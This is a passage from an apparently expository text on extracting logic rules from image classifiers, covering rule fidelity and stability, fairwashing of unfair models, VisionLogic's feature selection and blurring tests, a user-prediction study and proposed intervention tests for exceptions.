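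One could measure the overlap between two runs directly by comparing the filters they use. If each run uses 16 filters and they share 8, they use 24 different filters in total, so the overlap is 8/24, or 33%. This should be feasible for NeSyFOLD because all its networks start from the same pretrained VGG16 and change slowly, at a learning rate of 0.0000005, so filter 54 in one run probably still resembles filter 54 in another. NeSyViT's 128 neurons have no common starting point, so one would first have to match them by the images that activate them.

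It would also help to keep the network fixed and learn rules from different random halves of the images. If the rules change a lot, the network cannot be the reason, and the particular exceptions in any one program deserve little trust. Retraining the network before each extraction makes it unclear whether changes in the rules come from the choice of images or from real differences between networks.

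### Rules chosen to mislead

The mismatches between rules and network discussed so far have been accidental. But if many rule sets fit a network about equally well, someone who wants the network to look good can choose the most favorable one.

Suppose a network decides on 1,000 loan applications and refuses all 200 applicants from a minority group. Of these, 180 live in one district, where 20 other applicants also live. Its owner publishes this program:

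```
approve(X) :- applicant(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- lives_in_district_9(X).
```

The program refuses the 200 people in the district. It disagrees with the network about the 20 group members who live elsewhere and the 20 district residents who are not in the group, so its fidelity is 96%. The program doesn't include group membership, although that is the only thing the network uses.

Aïvodji and colleagues named this practice "fairwashing" in 2019. They showed that an algorithm can search systematically for short rule lists that closely match an unfair classifier's answers but score better on a standard measure of fairness. The search doesn't require access to the classifier's internals, so it works on any model you can query.

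Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a classifier for bail decisions that deliberately used race and gender, and showed law students explanations of it. The students were much more willing to trust the classifier when the explanation replaced race and gender with related attributes. That explanation closely matched the classifier's answers, and although the students knew the subject, they could not tell from the explanation what it omitted.

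Computing fidelity separately for each group can expose some of these cases. In the loan example, fidelity is 90% for the minority group and 97.5% for everyone else. Inspecting the 40 disagreements would reveal more, because the 20 people refused only by the network all belong to the minority group. The best test would be to change an applicant's group in the input, keep the district the same, and check whether the network's output changes.

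### VisionLogic

That last check is an intervention because it changes something and observes the effect, whereas fidelity and the typicality checks on activations only compare things that occur together. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions in extracting predicates from image classifiers.

VisionLogic starts with the network's last layer, which computes a score for each class by multiplying each feature (the output of one neuron in the previous layer) by a weight and adding up the results. For a given image, it ranks the features by how much they contribute to the predicted class's score. It then adds their contributions to all the class scores one feature at a time, and stops when the predicted class has the highest score.

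Here is an invented example with three features and two classes:

| Feature | Contribution to "bedroom" | Contribution to "living room" |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 5 | 1 |
| Lamp | 2 | 2 |
| Sofa | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

The network outputs "bedroom". VisionLogic adds the bed feature first, which puts "bedroom" ahead by 5 to 1, and stops. The bed feature is enough on its own, since the last layer would still output "bedroom" if all the other features were set to zero.

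This guarantee is exact, unlike a match between rules and answers on a test set. It also involves few features, with a median per image of one for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and three for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

However, the method is poorly suited to finding exceptions. In the example, the sofa reduced the lead of "bedroom" from 4 points to 1. If the sofa feature had responded twice as strongly, "living room" would have won by 7 points to 5. A sofa is therefore nearly an exception to this network's rule about beds, but VisionLogic leaves it out because features that count against the predicted class come last in the ranking.

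Geng and colleagues then turn each selected feature into a predicate. Its threshold for a class is the feature's lowest value among the training images of that class for which it was selected, or the highest if the feature's values are negative. On new images, more than 98% of the selected features already had a predicate for the class, and at least 97% of those passed the threshold.

They also found that many features are active on most images of a class but rarely needed to reproduce the answer. In one class, a feature of the vision transformer was active on 78.1% of the images but selected on only 10.0%. This matters for systems such as NeSyFOLD, because a rule learner whose only input is which features are active could easily build a rule on such a feature.

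### Blurring parts of the image

To find out what a predicate responds to, VisionLogic blurs part of the image and checks whether the predicate becomes false. It starts with the areas highlighted most strongly in a heatmap for the feature. If the predicate stays true, the method adds more weakly highlighted areas until the predicate becomes false or no areas are left to add. On samples of 100 images per network, it found a suitable region for 274 of 276 predicates in the transformer and 116 of 129 in ResNet-50.

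Geng and colleagues compared this with rectangles of about the same size placed at random. For ResNet-50, the random rectangles switched off 105 of the 129 predicates, nearly as many as the guided search, probably because the regions are large. The median region covered 46% of the image with the guided search and 61% with random placement. Blurring half a photograph will weaken many features wherever the blur falls, so passing the test is only modest evidence that the feature responds to the contents of that region. The transformer's regions were smaller, with a median of 24% for the guided search and 28% for random placement.

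The test also requires only that blurring a region change the predicate, not the network's answer. The selection step shows that the feature is enough to produce the answer, and the blurring step shows that the region affects the feature, but other features may make up for the loss and leave the answer unchanged. Recording the predicted class for every blurred image would show whether this happens, with almost no extra work. Another weakness, which Geng and colleagues acknowledge, is that blurred images are unlike those the network was trained on, so a feature may react to the blur itself.

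### Can people predict the network?

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the resulting explanations help people. They recruited 531 participants online, of whom 465 passed the screening. Each person saw photographs of two similar animals together with the network's answers and, in most groups, an explanation that marked regions of the image. They then predicted the network's answers for new photographs shown without explanations. The three rounds had 5, 10 and 15 examples, and each round had seven test photographs.

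The table shows each group's average accuracy divided by that of the group that saw no explanations. ACE and CRAFT are earlier methods for finding visual concepts, and the saliency maps highlight individual pixels.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saliency maps | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
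| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative for huskies and wolves, where the network had a bias to discover. By the third round, its users predicted 91% of the network's answers, compared with 70% for people without explanations. For otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than giving no explanation (p = 0.16), perhaps because only 18 people saw its explanations. No difference between the groups was significant for the foxes.

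Asking people to predict a network's answers tests an explanation better than asking whether they trust it, since a misleading explanation can raise trust. But it tests only whether their predictions agree with the network's answers, not whether they know which features it uses. Someone who learns to expect the answer "wolf" when there are pine trees will predict well if the network uses snow and the photographs with pine trees also have snow. The participants saw only marked regions rather than rules, so the study provides no evidence about whether people can understand or use exceptions.

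### Switching on an exception

A similar intervention could test an exception directly, by switching it on and checking whether the original network, with its own final layers, stops producing the conclusion.

Padalkar and colleagues' workshop program for kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms has a suitable exception. These are the relevant rules, without `target` and `X`:

```
kitchen :- cabinet1, not ab1, not ab2, not ab3.
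bedroom :- bed1.
ab2     :- not cabinet2, bed1.
```

The test could proceed as follows:

1. Choose photographs that both the network and the rules classify as kitchens, and on which `bed1` and `cabinet2` are inactive.
2. Replace the feature map of the `bed1` filter with one from a bedroom, strong enough to pass the threshold. Leave the other 511 maps as they are.
3. Run the network's final layers on the edited maps.
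4. Switch on `cabinet2` in the same way and run the final layers again.

The rules predict a specific answer for each run. If `bed1` is active, `ab2` blocks the kitchen rule, so the answer should change to "bedroom". If `cabinet2` is also active, `ab2` no longer holds, so the answer should change back to "kitchen".

The network will classify some photographs differently after any large edit, so the test needs a control, such as inserting an equally strong feature map into a filter that does not appear in the rules. If the network stopped predicting "kitchen" for 70% of the photographs after the edit to `bed1`, but for only 10% after edits to control filters, it would clearly depend on the exception. If both figures were 10%, the exception would describe a pattern in the images that the network does not use.

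If the network withdrew its conclusion, that would show that it depends on the filter, which is enough to call the exception faithful. It would not show that the filter works as an exception, because final layers that merely weigh evidence for and against "kitchen" could also change their answer. Two further measurements would help to distinguish these cases. The first is whether the effect of `bed1` depends on how strongly the cabinet filters respond. It should not if `bed1` is an exception, because an exception in a logic program blocks its rule however strong the evidence for the conclusion is. The second is whether the network changes its answer at the same norm on different photographs, since an exception takes effect at a fixed threshold. If the answer changed at a norm of 4 on one photograph and 9 on another, the threshold in the rules would be an artefact of binarization.

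A negative result would be harder to interpret. The NeSyFOLD-G paper notes that groups of filters in the last layer jointly represent a concept. A real bed might activate seven filters, so the network may ignore one that is switched on alone. Switching on the whole group would be a fairer test. Switching off one filter may also have no effect, because the others still respond.

One could also edit the photograph instead of the feature maps, for example by pasting a bed into a kitchen. All the filters that respond to beds would then react together, as they do to a real bed. But the pasted bed may cover cabinets and activate filters unrelated to the exception. If both tests gave the same result, neither test's flaw could easily explain it.

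The NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT papers report no test of this kind, and no such test seems to have been published for any extracted program with abnormality predicates. Researchers have run parts of it in other work. Adding "twitter" to a text suppressed a feature of GPT-2, as the absence rule for that feature predicts, but the experiment measured only that feature, not the model's final answer. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed a network's answer, but this tested a condition that supports a class, not an exception.

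In the workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues tested the hand-written beach rule, which requires sand and water. They took the two predicates from a network trained on deserts, highways and lakes, and the rule was true of 690 out of 1,000 beach photographs. This suggests that the filters respond to something more general than the classes they were trained on. But the researchers applied the rule only to beaches, so the result does not show how many lakes with sandy shores it would also accept. The rule's answers also cannot be compared with the network's, because the network has no class for beaches.

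### Rough rules as an audit tool

Padalkar and colleagues defend extracted rules on practical grounds. The learner lists the rules that cover the most training images first, so a strong bias in the network should show up in the first few rules. An expert can read these and suggest changes to the training data. Padalkar and colleagues argue that the retrained network will very likely be less biased, because the rules have high fidelity at least for a small number of classes.

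This is a good defence if auditors use the rules to form suspicions about the network. A rule that classifies desert roads by the sky gives an auditor something specific to test, for example by replacing the sky in some photographs. If the suspicion is wrong, the auditor has lost only a few hours. The rules don't have to be unique, stable or even very faithful for this, as long as they point to real problems often enough to be worth checking. An expert who reads several rival rule sets may find more to test than one who reads only the best set.

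Extracted rules are weak evidence that a network does not use a particular shortcut. If no rule includes the sky, the network may ignore the sky, but it is also possible that the extraction produced one of several equally good rule sets that happened to use other filters, or that a filter was given the wrong name. A shortcut may also affect only images on which the rules and the network disagree. With 93% fidelity on 2,000 photographs, they disagree on 140, and a shortcut that decides the network's answer for 50 photographs could lie entirely among these. NeSyBiCor has this problem when it judges whether retraining has removed a bias by counting undesired concepts in the extracted rules.

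Who extracts the rules also matters. An auditor with access to the network can choose the learner and its settings, examine where the rules and the network disagree, and intervene on the inputs. If the network's owner supplies only a finished program, the auditor loses these options, and a high reported fidelity does not make up for that.
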